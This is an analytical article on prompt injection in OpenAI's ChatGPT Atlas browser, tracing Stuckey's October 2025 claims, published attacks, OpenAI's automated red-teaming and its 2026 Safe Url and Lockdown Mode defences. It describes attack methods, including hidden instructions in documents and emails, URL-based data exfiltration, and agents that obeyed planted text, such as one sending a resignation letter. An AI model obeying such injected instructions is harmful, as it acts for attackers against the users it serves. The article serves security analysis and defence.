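# Dane Stuckey's October 2025 claims about prompt injection in ChatGPT Atlas, and how they held up

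## What Stuckey claimed in October 2025

ChatGPT Atlas was a web browser with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, built in. OpenAI launched it for Mac on 21 October 2025 and closed it on 9 August 2026. Users could open a chat panel beside any web page and ask about its contents. Subscribers to the Plus, Pro and Business plans also got a preview of agent mode, in which ChatGPT viewed pages, clicked and typed in the user's browser. In one example from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), a user planning a dinner party gives the agent a recipe, and it finds a grocery shop, fills the cart and orders delivery.

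Because the agent worked inside the user's own browser, it could act in accounts the user had already signed in to. OpenAI did not allow it to run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or reach other applications on the computer. According to OpenAI's help page, which the British programmer and blogger Simon Willison quoted on launch day, the agent also could not use saved passwords or autofill data, or read or write ChatGPT's stored memories of the user. Willison (2025) was still unimpressed, because the main defence seemed to him to be a user who watched the agent the whole time.

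Stuckey was worried about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content an AI system reads so that the system serves the attacker instead of the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to go through the morning's unread email and draft replies. One message, from a stranger, could contain a paragraph, perhaps in white type on a white background, telling the agent to find a bank statement elsewhere in the inbox and forward it. The agent has to read the message to do its job, and it may follow the stranger's instructions instead of the user's.

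The weakness is that a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of tokens (words and pieces of words), and nothing in the stream reliably marks the request as an instruction and the email as content. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in an essay that Willison quoted on the same day, explained why the obvious fixes fail. If developers mark off untrusted text with special markers, attackers include the markers in their own text. If developers train the model to rank some instructions above others, attackers claim the higher rank. If developers add a second model to check the first, attackers can target that model too. George Chalhoub of University College London similarly told Nolan (2025), in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*, that some risk will always remain in systems that interpret natural language and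 then act on it.

In its launch post, OpenAI warned users about hidden instructions and conceded that its safeguards "will not stop every attack". For details, it referred readers to a July document about ChatGPT agent, the earlier product from which agent mode came. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, gave a fuller answer a day later, on 22 October, in a long post on X. He had held that job for a year. Before that, he had spent more than ten years in senior security roles at the data-analytics firm Palantir, according to SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO*. He wrote under his own name, but OpenAI pointed to his post when Nolan asked for comment, so it also served as the company's position.

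### The seven claims

*Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) contains most of Stuckey's wording, and a repost on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange OKX has the rest. Seven of Stuckey's claims matter for what came later. Some describe how things stood, and others set a goal, make a promise or give advice, which affects how far anyone can hold Stuckey to them.

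1. Prompt injection is unsolved. This is a description, and a blunt one: "a frontier, unsolved security problem". Stuckey did not say whether a solution would ever come. OpenAI went further in December, when, as Fortune (2025) reported, it called a full solution unlikely ever to arrive. The admission was also less unusual than it may sound. Perplexity, which makes the rival AI browser Comet, was already using almost the same phrase, as The Hacker News (2025) noted.

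2. Adversaries will invest heavily in attacks. Stuckey expected them to "spend significant time and resources" on fooling the agent. This too is a description, of how attackers behave, but in the future tense, so events could prove it wrong. He gave a range of motives. At the mild end an attacker might want to tilt the agent's opinion while it shops; at the other end, to make it fetch and leak private email or login credentials.

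3. People should one day be able to trust the agent as they would their "most competent, trustworthy, and security-aware colleague or friend". Stuckey called this a long-term goal. He attached no date to it and no measure of success.

4. Training and overlapping guardrails reduce the risk. Here Stuckey described work already done. OpenAI had carried out extensive red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses before others do. It had rewarded the model in training for ignoring malicious instructions, and it had added systems to detect and block attacks. He also used the phrase "defense in depth", a security term for several overlapping safeguards, so that one failure does not expose the user. What he left out was any attack success rate, the share of attempts in a given test that make the agent do what the attacker wants. Without one, a reader could not tell whether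 these layers stopped half of all attacks or nearly all of them.

5. Rapid response will block attack campaigns. This is the nearest thing to a promise among the seven, and it has a qualifier. OpenAI would identify and block campaigns quickly "as we become aware of them". That covers attacks someone has noticed. It offers nothing to the people an attack reaches first, and Stuckey did not say how quick "quickly" was.

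6. Users can protect themselves. The advice had three parts. The first was logged-out mode, which runs the agent without access to the user's signed-in accounts; Stuckey recommended it for any task that did not need them. If a task did need an account, he advised narrow requests on very trusted sites. Adding ingredients to a shopping cart was generally safer, in his example, than telling the agent to review one's email and take whatever action seemed necessary. The last part was Watch Mode, a safeguard for sensitive sites. It would alert the user to the nature of the site and pause the agent if the user moved away from the tab. The advice therefore contains a factual statement about how the product behaves, and anyone with a copy of Atlas could check it.

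7. Society will adapt, as it did to computer viruses. Stuckey wrote that technology, society and "the risk mitigation strategy" have to "co-evolve", and that everyone should learn responsible use, as with viruses in the early 2000s. This is mostly advice to the public, with a hopeful forecast inside it.

Stuckey also made two points that Willison left out. He opened by conceding that the agent could make mistakes without an attacker, such as buying the wrong product or forgetting to check with the user before an important step. Near the end, he said OpenAI planned to add more guardrails and controls over time.

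### The replies from security writers

Willison answered within hours. He had been writing about prompt injection for about three years, and he was glad to see OpenAI's security chief publicly call it unsolved. He then used the second claim to argue against the fourth. If adversaries will spend time and money on attacks, he argued, guardrails that nearly always work are no solution, because in application security "99% is a failing grade". A filter that stops 99 attempts in 100 would be excellent against accidents, but an attacker who can try 100 independent variations has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through, and can then use it on everybody. For the same reason, he worried that talk of defence in depth would give people a false sense of security.

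Willison's objection to the colleague comparison was different. He wrote that he would let a trusted friend use his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it. An AI system cannot be held to account in that way, and more training would not change this, though it may make the agent harder to fool.

Willison liked rapid response. OpenAI runs a central service and can watch its whole user base for new patterns of attack, so a successful trick should stop working soon, though that doesn't help its first victims. He also thought logged-out mode was "very smart", and he already used coding agents in much the same way, with a browser that wasn't logged in to any of his accounts. He found logged-in mode "scary" because users have to judge which sites count as very trusted and which requests are narrow enough, which he thought was an unfair burden for almost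 anybody. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI's Atlas browser promises ultimate convenience* (2025) made the same complaint a week later, accusing OpenAI of shifting responsibility for safety onto unsuspecting consumers.

Watch Mode was the one safeguard Willison could test on the spot. He sent the agent to GitHub, the code-hosting site, and then to an online bank. Neither seemed to trigger Watch Mode, and the agent kept navigating after he switched to another application. He tried only two sites on one afternoon, and Stuckey had described a pause when the user leaves the tab, which is not quite what Willison did. But Willison also saw no sign of the alert, and OpenAI's launch post had named financial institutions as the kind of site where the agent would stop until the user was watching. The post said "specific sensitive sites", so perhaps his bank was not among them. OpenAI's message on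 supervision was also mixed. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) reports that chief executive Sam Altman said of agent mode at the launch, "You can watch it or you don't have to."

Willison doubted that the average computer user ever learned to avoid viruses. He noted that the fight against them has gone better on phones, where the operating system tightly restricts what software can do. If he is right about the history, restricting what browser agents can do matters far more than educating the public.

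A second practitioner, who had lectured on the subject at the Black Hat security conference in 2024, went through the post line by line on the blog mbgsec. That reply, which shares Willison's title, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, is harsher about both training and rapid response. OpenAI had promoted an earlier training method, the instruction hierarchy, which teaches a model to prioritize some sources of instructions over others. The writer thought this had made no difference to attackers, and that blocking attacks one at a time was also futile because attackers now generate an endless supply of working ones automatically. The writer accepted the comparison with malware and concluded from it that lists of bad prompts will fail as antivirus software's lists of bad files did. The reply proposed hard boundaries instead, such as a rule that the agent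 cannot touch GitHub without a person's approval, though the writer admitted that rules covering whole sites would make the agent less useful and wear users down until they approved everything.

The two critics disagree about claim 5. Willison's view depends on new attacks being scarce enough that blocking each one delays attackers. If attackers can produce new ones with almost no effort, the mbgsec writer has the stronger argument. Stuckey's post contained nothing to settle the question.

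### The first week's demonstrations

People had begun attacking Atlas before Stuckey wrote. On launch day a pseudonymous researcher, P1njc70r, hid an instruction in barely legible grey text in a Google Docs document and asked ChatGPT about the document. ChatGPT printed a phrase the researcher had chosen instead of a summary. Tangermann reported in *OpenAI’s New AI Browser Is Already Falling Victim to Prompt Injection Attacks* that the technology news site The Register had repeated the trick. This was a simple prompt injection, in which text in a document overrode the user's request. The output was harmless, however, and agent mode played no evident part, since a summary needs only the chat panel. The model might still refuse a harmful instruction, such as one to forward someone's bank statement.

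The next demonstration did involve agent mode. On 22 October the hacker Pliny the Liberator, who is also pseudonymous, rigged the buttons on his own website so that clicking any of them would place a phishing link on the user's clipboard. The agent visited the site and clicked one. The next time the user pasted something into the address bar, the link would lead to a fake login page. Android Authority's *OpenAI's Atlas browser has a security flaw* (2025) quotes Pliny's explanation that the agent had "clearly been trained to recognize prompt injections" but could not see the code behind the button. Strictly, this was not prompt injection, although press reports called it that, because the agent obeyed no hidden instruction and merely clicked a button with a hidden side effect. The demonstration is mixed evidence for claim 4, since the attacker credited the training with working but still found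 a way around it.

NeuralTrust, a company that sells security for AI agents, published the address-bar attack on 24 October. Atlas used the same box for web addresses and requests to ChatGPT. Martí Jordà, an engineer at NeuralTrust, built a string that looked like a web address but contained a deliberate error and instructions in ordinary English. When a user pasted it into the box, Atlas failed to parse it as an address and passed the whole string to ChatGPT as if the user had typed a request. In the demonstration, the agent then opened NeuralTrust's own website. *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* (Jordà, 2025) also described a version that would delete files from the user's Google Drive, but did not demonstrate it. Unlike an attack that uses text planted on a web page, this one requires the user to copy and paste the string. It also looks easier to fix than most, because the fault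 was in how the browser sorted its input. Jordà's first recommendation was that Atlas should refuse ambiguous strings and never treat them as requests.

NeuralTrust found and published the flaw on the same day, which left OpenAI no time to fix it. Tangermann reports in *Serious New Hack Discovered Against OpenAI’s New AI Browser* that OpenAI did not answer The Register's questions about the flaw.

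Two more security vendors published findings in the same days, and neither attack went through agent mode. The Hacker News reported that SquareX had shown how a malicious browser extension could draw a fake ChatGPT sidebar over the real one and give the user harmful advice. This attack deceives the user, who must first install the extension or visit a site with its own fake sidebar. LayerX's finding, made public on 28 October, was a flaw in ChatGPT's memory feature that LayerX said could let an attacker run code on the victim's machine (Underhill, 2025, *LayerX Exposes Critical Flaw in OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas Browser*). The independent researcher Lukasz Olejnik explained that a malicious page uses the victim's signed-in session to write a hidden note into ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT then loads and follows the note in every later chat, on any device. The underlying fault is an old kind of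 web vulnerability, and it affected ChatGPT accounts in general. Olejnik, in *Security vulnerabilities in AI-powered web browsers*, judged the practical risk higher in Atlas because its users were usually signed in already and its protection against phishing was weaker.

The most alarming results that week involved browsers other than Atlas. Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported on launch day that Comet had followed instructions hidden in a screenshot in nearly invisible text. Another AI browser, Fellou, had done worse. After merely visiting a page, it opened the user's Gmail and passed the subject line of a recent message to the attacker. Willison described both cases, which are examples of the private-data leaks Stuckey had warned about.

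Johann Rehberger, a researcher who specialises in prompt injection, gave The Register perhaps the fairest assessment of Atlas. He said OpenAI's guardrails and security controls did make exploitation harder, but carefully written web content could still trick Atlas into printing an attacker's text or using its tools to take actions. The Google Docs demonstration showed Atlas printing an attacker's text. None of the published attacks on Atlas described here used text on a web page to make the agent use its tools against its user.

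## OpenAI's December 2025 account of automated red-teaming

In December 2025, OpenAI published an attack that its own software had found, in which planted text made the agent use its tools against its user. No attack of this kind had appeared in Atlas's first week.

Before its December account, OpenAI published *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), an explainer for ordinary users dated 7 November. It repeated much of Stuckey's post, including the forecast about attackers' time and resources, the description of Watch Mode and the comparison with computer viruses. It kept his word "frontier" but softened "unsolved" to "challenging research problem". The change matters little, since OpenAI conceded in the same text that making models robust to such attacks is "a hard, open problem".

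OpenAI also wrote in the early November explainer that red-teamers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours on prompt injection alone, and that it paid independent researchers who could show a realistic way to expose users' data. It ran AI monitors that it could update quickly when a new attack turned up. The monitors could also catch people testing injections on OpenAI's platform before using them on anyone. Stuckey's second claim was a prediction that adversaries would invest heavily, but OpenAI said it had "not yet seen significant adoption of this technique by attackers".

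Six weeks later, OpenAI published *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a longer and more technical post. It accompanied a security update that gave all Atlas users a retrained agent model with stronger safeguards around it. OpenAI made the update because its internal testing had found a new class of successful prompt injections.

### How the automated attacker works

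The testing relied on what OpenAI called an automated attacker, a language model that it had trained to write prompt injections against a browser agent. One attempt goes roughly like this:

1. The automated attacker drafts an injection that aims at some harmful result, such as an email or a bank transfer the user never asked for.
2. It sends the draft to a simulator, which runs the target agent as if the agent had come across the text in the middle of a task.
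3. The simulator returns a full record of the run, with the agent's reasoning as well as its actions.
4. The automated attacker revises the draft in light of that record and tries again, several times over.
5. It commits to a final version, which succeeds or fails. Training rewards success, so the model gradually gets better at writing injections that work.

The revising in steps 2 to 4 happens within a single attempt, while the learning in step 5 builds up over many attempts and changes the model itself.

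OpenAI gave three reasons for using this kind of training by trial, error and reward, which is known as reinforcement learning. First, serious attacks take many steps, and reinforcement learning can work even when the result is clear only at the end. To leak a document, for example, the agent has to open the mailbox, find the file, address a message and send it before anyone can tell whether the injection worked. Second, OpenAI wanted to use its most capable models as attackers, so that the testing would get harder as the models improved. Third, the method can use a lot of computing power, and it resembles the way human attackers try things and keep what works. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because outside attackers get better models as well.

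OpenAI's more distinctive advantage is the record in step 3. When an injection fails and the agent finishes the user's task, an outsider learns only that the attack failed. The automated attacker can see whether the agent overlooked the hidden text or read it and grew suspicious of, say, an unfamiliar address. Each failure calls for a different change to the attack. OpenAI does not show users the agent's full reasoning, so it expected this access to improve its chances of staying ahead of outside attackers. VentureBeat pointed out that most companies deploying AI agents cannot see this reasoning in the models they use, and few could afford to copy the method. OpenAI's advantage is still limited, because an outside attacker needs only one serious weakness that OpenAI missed.

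As for results, OpenAI reported that most earlier automated red-teaming had found simple failures, such as getting an agent to print a certain phrase or make one wrong tool call. The new system could steer an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had appeared neither in OpenAI's human red-teaming nor in outsiders' reports. That speaks well for the method, but it also qualifies Stuckey's fourth claim, because the "extensive red-teaming" he cited at launch had evidently left gaps. OpenAI did not describe the new strategies, apart from one demonstration. (A later attacker, the subject of *GPT-Red* (2026), also learned to plant injections in images.)

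### The resignation email

In the demonstration, the automated attacker places a malicious email in the user's inbox, with hidden instructions telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent opens the email, treats the instructions as authoritative and sends the resignation letter. It never writes the out-of-office reply. After the update, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, the agent detects the injection and asks the user how to proceed.

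In the same post, OpenAI again told users to keep their requests narrow, though it said this only makes attacks harder. The request in this example, to write an out-of-office reply, was about as narrow as an email task gets, but the agent still read the malicious message and obeyed it. Narrowing a request may do little to limit what the agent reads. Logged-out mode would have stopped this attack, but the agent cannot write an out-of-office reply without access to the account.

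OpenAI also told users to check confirmation requests carefully, because its agents ask for approval before certain consequential actions, such as sending an email. It did not explain why that safeguard failed to stop the resignation email. The simulated user may have approved the message, or the agent may never have asked. The difference matters because a confirmation step is much weaker if an injection can make the agent skip it than if the surrounding software enforces it.

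The December advice did not name Watch Mode, although OpenAI had described it in full in November. The omission proves little by itself, but it left Willison's failed attempts to trigger the feature unexplained. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, described Watch Mode as a feature that makes users confirm sensitive actions, whereas OpenAI had described a pause when the user leaves the tab.

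### From a found attack to a new model

When the automated attacker finds a new class of successful injections, OpenAI trains the agent further on them, a method called adversarial training. The agent learns to ignore the planted instructions and carry on with the user's task. OpenAI prioritizes the attacks that the current agent fails to resist, and it repeats the process as the attacker improves. OpenAI put one such retrained model into Atlas in the December update.

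Some fixes lie outside the model. The record of a successful attack may show that a monitor missed something, or that the standing safety instructions in the model's context need rewriting. OpenAI said it also watches for attacks by outsiders and can feed their techniques into the same loop to prepare for both the original attacks and variations on them.

This gave more substance to Stuckey's fifth claim, the promise of rapid response. By December, OpenAI was also using that phrase for attacks it discovered itself, which it could fix before they harmed anyone. It had also partly addressed the mbgsec critic's objection about automatically generated attacks, since it was now generating them itself and training against whole classes of attack.

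Whether that is enough depends on how well the training generalizes to new attacks. A model that has learned to resist the resignation email will probably resist close variants, but it may not resist an injection built on an idea the automated attacker never tried. OpenAI published no data on such injections and did not say how long the loop takes from discovery to fix.

Stuckey played a small part in the December announcement. Nolan quotes him saying that OpenAI, which wanted to keep ahead of its adversaries, was putting a lot of money into automated red-teaming, reinforcement learning and "rapid response loops", but doesn't say when or where he said this. The quotation closely matches the company's post. The aim is a little more ambitious than October's, since staying ahead of attackers goes further than reacting to them.

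### "Unsolved" becomes "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'"

The wording shifted over the two months, and some of the shifts matter more than others.

| | Stuckey, October | OpenAI, November | OpenAI, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the problem | "a frontier, unsolved security problem" | "a frontier, challenging research problem" | "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" |
| Whom the agent should match | "your most competent, trustworthy, and security-aware colleague or friend" | "your most trustworthy and security-savvy colleague or friend" | "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend" |
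| Comparison | Computer viruses | Computer viruses and scams | Scams and social engineering |

In December, OpenAI told its users not to expect a solution to prompt injection, which goes further than calling the problem unsolved. It also wrote that the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging", so it could lower the risk but not promise that a given attack would fail. OpenAI barely changed the colleague standard, though it replaced "most competent" with "highly competent" and dropped "trustworthy".

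By comparing prompt injection to scams instead of viruses, OpenAI was preparing users for a risk that it would manage indefinitely. Viruses came under better control on phones, but nobody expects to eliminate fraud.

In principle, an agent that attackers will always be able to fool can still deserve the trust people give a careful colleague. Careful colleagues fall for scams too, and their employers go on trusting them because it happens rarely and the damage is usually limited. On that reading, the colleague standard requires a low failure rate, which is possible without a complete solution to prompt injection.

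But scams against people are harder to repeat than prompt injections. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) discusses why people resist manipulation better than language models do. It says that successful cons are often slow, because the con artist has to wear down the victim's judgement. In one of its examples, a caller posing as a police officer needed a long phone call to persuade fast-food managers to strip-search employees. Every Atlas agent user has the same model, so an attacker can send the same email to all of them, and it may work on a large share without extra effort for each victim.

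Some evidence suggests that attacks carry over in this way, even between different models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Some strategies worked for many harmful tasks and on several model families. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models worked on other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time.

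Having one model for everybody also helps the defender, because OpenAI can protect every user by retraining it once, which no employer can do with its staff. So the colleague comparison holds up only if OpenAI usually fixes an attack before it harms many people, and, again, OpenAI did not disclose how quickly it fixes them.

Schneier and Raghavan also describe an "interruption reflex", which makes people stop and ask someone when a request feels wrong. A restaurant worker who hears a strange order can ask the manager, but they argue that a language model tends to just make the decision. The updated Atlas agent did something like asking the manager when it flagged the resignation email. This is only one case, and OpenAI chose it, but it suggests that training can provide part of what Schneier and Raghavan found missing. Training still cannot make an agent accountable, and accountability was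 the reason Willison had given for trusting a friend with his browser.

The Decoder objected to the scam comparison. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, so educating people helps, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical weakness in the model that only the developer can repair. The Decoder accused OpenAI of shifting responsibility onto users, or at least of implying that people should tolerate agents that fall for scams because humans do too. The criticism of the comparison is sound, but the charge of shifting responsibility is only partly fair, because most of the post describes OpenAI's own work. The post does close with advice to users, however, and as the resignation email shows, a user could follow much of that advice and still become a victim.

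### Would more red-teaming be enough?

Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido Security, told Nolan that red-teaming "can catch obvious failures" but doesn't fix the underlying problem. He said ordinary browsers treat everything on the web as untrusted, whereas an AI browser lets web content influence what it does. He thought it reasonable to doubt that the trade-off made sense for everyday users until such systems had much clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they follow.

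Eriksen probably underestimated the red-teaming, because an attack that unfolds over dozens of steps and that human testers had missed is not an obvious failure. His main point still holds, though, because further training does not separate instructions from content. George Chalhoub makes much the same point in Nolan's article, warning that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". He said this in October, so he was not responding to the new method, but nothing in the December post contradicts him.

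OpenAI's answer to this sort of criticism was that it could make attacks "increasingly difficult and costly" without making them impossible. That is a respectable goal, since attackers give up when attacks stop being profitable. But profitability depends on how widely an attacker can reuse an injection. Suppose a working injection costs $50,000 to find. That is far too much to spend on robbing one person, but spread over 10,000 victims it is $5 each. Raising the cost of discovery therefore protects users mainly when combined with fast fixes, which reduce the number of people an attacker can reach before the injection stops working.

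OpenAI published no attack success rate for the agent, before or after the update, so readers had only a single example and the company's word that risk was falling. OpenAI could have tested the old and new models on the same injections, leaving out any it had used in training. A better test would also have retrained the automated attacker against the new model and measured how much more computing it needed to find a successful attack, which would approximate the cost OpenAI wanted to raise. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had released a figure for its Claude Opus 4.5 model. The Decoder reports that targeted attacks succeeded against that model more than three times in ten. Such figures depend heavily on the test, especially on how many tries the attacker gets.

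The British government's National Cyber Security Centre had reached a similar view two weeks earlier. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, wrote on 8 December in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated". He compared it with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a website runs as a command in the site's database. Developers can prevent SQL injection by telling the database which parts of a query are data, but language models have no equivalent setting. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* cited the two warnings together as a sign that others shared OpenAI's view.

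OpenAI wrote mostly about making the agent more resistant to prompt injection, and mentioned system-level safeguards without describing them. David C advised designers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to rely more on deterministic safeguards, which are fixed technical limits that hold whatever the model does. For example, he recommended that a model reading a stranger's email have no more privileges than the stranger. That rule would have blocked the resignation email attack even with the old model, but it would also have made the agent much less useful for handling mail. He added that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

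The research firm Gartner had already told companies to ban AI browsers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers*. OpenAI kept agent mode running, but by March 2026 its engineers were also arguing in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* for systems that limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

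## The 2026 shift towards limiting the damage of an attack

Those engineers were Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu, and OpenAI published their argument on 11 March 2026. In December, OpenAI had focused on finding attacks and training the model to refuse them. Shadwell and Spânu assumed that some attacks would get past the model, and asked what an agent should still be able to do when one did. OpenAI already had two safeguards based on this principle: a check on the links its agents open, which it explained in January, and an optional setting called Lockdown Mode, which it released in February.

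### Why filters miss the newer attacks

In early prompt injections, an attacker could simply edit a Wikipedia article to include direct instructions to visiting AI agents, and models often followed them. Newer models follow such instructions less often. According to Shadwell and Spânu, attackers have responded by borrowing from social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up information or access.

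Their example is an email that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025. It is made to look like a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring, and much of it covers routine office tasks, such as finishing job descriptions and checking a budget with the finance department. One task is to find an employee's name and address in the inbox. The email then claims that the reader's AI assistant has full authorization to process employee profiles, and tells the assistant to submit the details to a "compliance validation system".

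In testing, this email worked 50 per cent of the time, though OpenAI did not give the number of trials. The figure describes one attack paired with one user request, so it is not a general success rate for prompt injection against ChatGPT. The request also suited the attacker unusually well, because the user asked for deep research on the day's emails and told ChatGPT to read every source that might contain information about "my new employee process".

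Security specialists often recommend an "AI firewall", a program that sits between the agent and the outside world and classifies incoming text as malicious or normal. Shadwell and Spânu wrote that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. To classify the restructuring email correctly, a filter would need to verify whether the meeting took place and whether the compliance system belonged to the user's employer, which it could not do from the email alone.

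They compared the agent to a customer-service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. The worker deals with strangers, some of whom lie about a missing refund or make threats. The employer sets rules but expects that someone will eventually fool the worker, so the company's software caps refunds and flags likely phishing emails to limit the losses.

The comparison works best for harms that can be capped. A company can limit refunds to $50, but it can't limit the harm from leaked private email in the same way, because a single message may do all the damage. For email, the useful limit is on where information can go. Shadwell and Spânu approached this through source-sink analysis, a method from traditional security engineering. An attacker needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or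 sending information to a third party). In their example, the email is the source and submitting the employee's details is the sink. An assistant that handles email has to read it, so the sink is usually easier to control.

David C had given similar advice in December, and the mbgsec writer had asked for hard boundaries in October. OpenAI's version was milder than either. Its stated goal was that dangerous actions and transfers of sensitive information should not happen "silently or without appropriate safeguards", which would still allow both once the user has agreed.

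### Safe Url

Most of the attacks OpenAI sees against ChatGPT try to make it send secret information from a conversation to an outsider. Shadwell and Spânu wrote that most of those they know of fail because safety training makes the model refuse. Safe Url is for cases in which the model complies.

A URL can carry data. When a browser loads a page, the site receives the full URL and often logs it. If an attacker gets the model to load a URL on the attacker's site that ends with the user's email address, the attacker can read the email address in the log. The user may see nothing, because loading an embedded image or a link preview is enough. Shadwell and Spânu had described this leak and the defence against it in OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026).

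They gave two reasons against relying on a rule that the agent may open only well-known sites. Many reputable sites can forward a visitor elsewhere, so a link to a trusted site may lead to the attacker's. A strict list of allowed sites would also produce so many warnings that users would learn to click through them.

Safe Url checks the exact address instead. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that records public web pages, as a search engine does, without access to users' conversations or accounts. If the crawler has already recorded an address, the agent can load it automatically, because an address that exists independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If the crawler hasn't recorded it, the system either has the agent try something else or shows the user the address with a warning that it may include information from the conversation.

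In March, Shadwell and Spânu described Safe Url as detecting when information from the conversation is about to be sent out. According to the January description, however, it checks whether the crawler has seen the address before, so it does not need to recognize the secret. This makes it harder to evade, because scrambling a secret still produces an unfamiliar address. But a harmless page will also trigger the warning if the crawler has never seen it.

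Johann Rehberger, who had assessed Atlas for The Register in its first week, wrote the most detailed outside review of OpenAI's paper *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. His post on his blog Embrace The Red, *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, called the check a significant improvement. Small leaks remain possible even through addresses the crawler knows, as OpenAI acknowledged. Rehberger also worried that some of OpenAI's developers might not know about the check and would leave it out of their products. ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps had previously lacked an earlier version of it.

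OpenAI claimed only that Safe Url stops the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the URL. It does nothing about false or malicious content on the page. It would probably not have stopped December's resignation email, because that email went to the user's chief executive and gave no secret to an outsider.

### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode restricts far more. OpenAI first offered it to organisations on four plans (Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers) in OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 13 February. On 4 June the company began extending it to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. The help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists the restrictions:

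| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web; uploads and image generation still work |
| Deep research | Off |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Canvas, a workspace for writing and code | Code that ChatGPT writes there cannot reach the network |
| File downloads | Off; ChatGPT can still read files the user uploads |
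| Connected apps, personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the protections |
| Connected apps, managed workplaces | Administrators choose the apps and actions |

The restriction on browsing is a deterministic safeguard, meaning that it works even when the model follows the injected instructions. Normally, opening a page sends a request to that page's server, and the request can carry stolen data. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT instead reads a copy that OpenAI has already stored. An injection may still cause the model to request an address containing the user's private data, but the request never leaves OpenAI's network, so the attacker receives nothing. The drawback is that search results may be out of date or missing.

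Lockdown Mode blocks only the last stage of a data theft, when the data leaves. Prompt injections hidden in a stored page or an uploaded file can still distort ChatGPT's answer. OpenAI did not guarantee that the setting would stop all theft, because data might escape through apps that remain switched on, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. The setting also has no effect on network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

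For Atlas, the important entry in the table is agent mode, the feature Stuckey had written about. OpenAI explained in February that it disables some features entirely "when we can't provide strong deterministic guarantees of data safety", which implies that it had no such guarantee for agent mode. In December it had called guarantees of this kind challenging, and Lockdown Mode did not solve that problem, since it removes the capabilities that cause it. Lockdown Mode gave users a reliable way to turn the agent off, but this did not help someone who wanted the agent to fill a shopping cart.

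The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* made the same complaint more broadly, that ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful. OpenAI acknowledged the trade-off. In February it described the setting as suited to a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and unnecessary for most users. That advice may be sensible for ordinary chats, but it is harder to accept for people who let an agent work in their signed-in accounts, because an attacker can send the same malicious email to anyone.

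### The "Elevated Risk" labels

OpenAI offered clearer warnings to people who kept the riskier features on. The February announcement introduced a standard "Elevated Risk" label for certain features of ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex that connect to the network. OpenAI illustrated the label with a Codex settings screen that explains what changes when a developer grants internet access. Atlas's agent mode already had a notice at launch that "there is always some risk" from attackers, according to Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025).

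OpenAI said it would remove a label once security advances had "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". Its help page, *Elevated Risk labels*, says only that the company "may" remove a label once it decides that the risks are "reasonably mitigated". Neither version includes a test that an outsider could apply, such as a maximum attack success rate, so the decision rests entirely with OpenAI. OpenAI also offers labelled features on an early-access basis, outside its standard warranties.

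There is no public sign that OpenAI ever removed the label from Atlas. Its release notes for the browser, *ChatGPT Atlas*, don't mention a removal up to their last entry on 10 March, and neither does its closure notice, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. The release notes are weak evidence, since they don't record the label being added either and they stop five months before Atlas closed. Still, OpenAI had a reason to announce a removal, because it would have been a security milestone.

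### What users still had to decide

Willison had objected in October that Atlas left security decisions to people who could not reasonably make them. The 2026 measures partly address this objection. Safe Url doesn't require users to make a decision when an address is already public, and a workplace administrator can impose Lockdown Mode on employees. On a personal account, Lockdown Mode lets users make a single choice instead of many small judgements about sites and requests.

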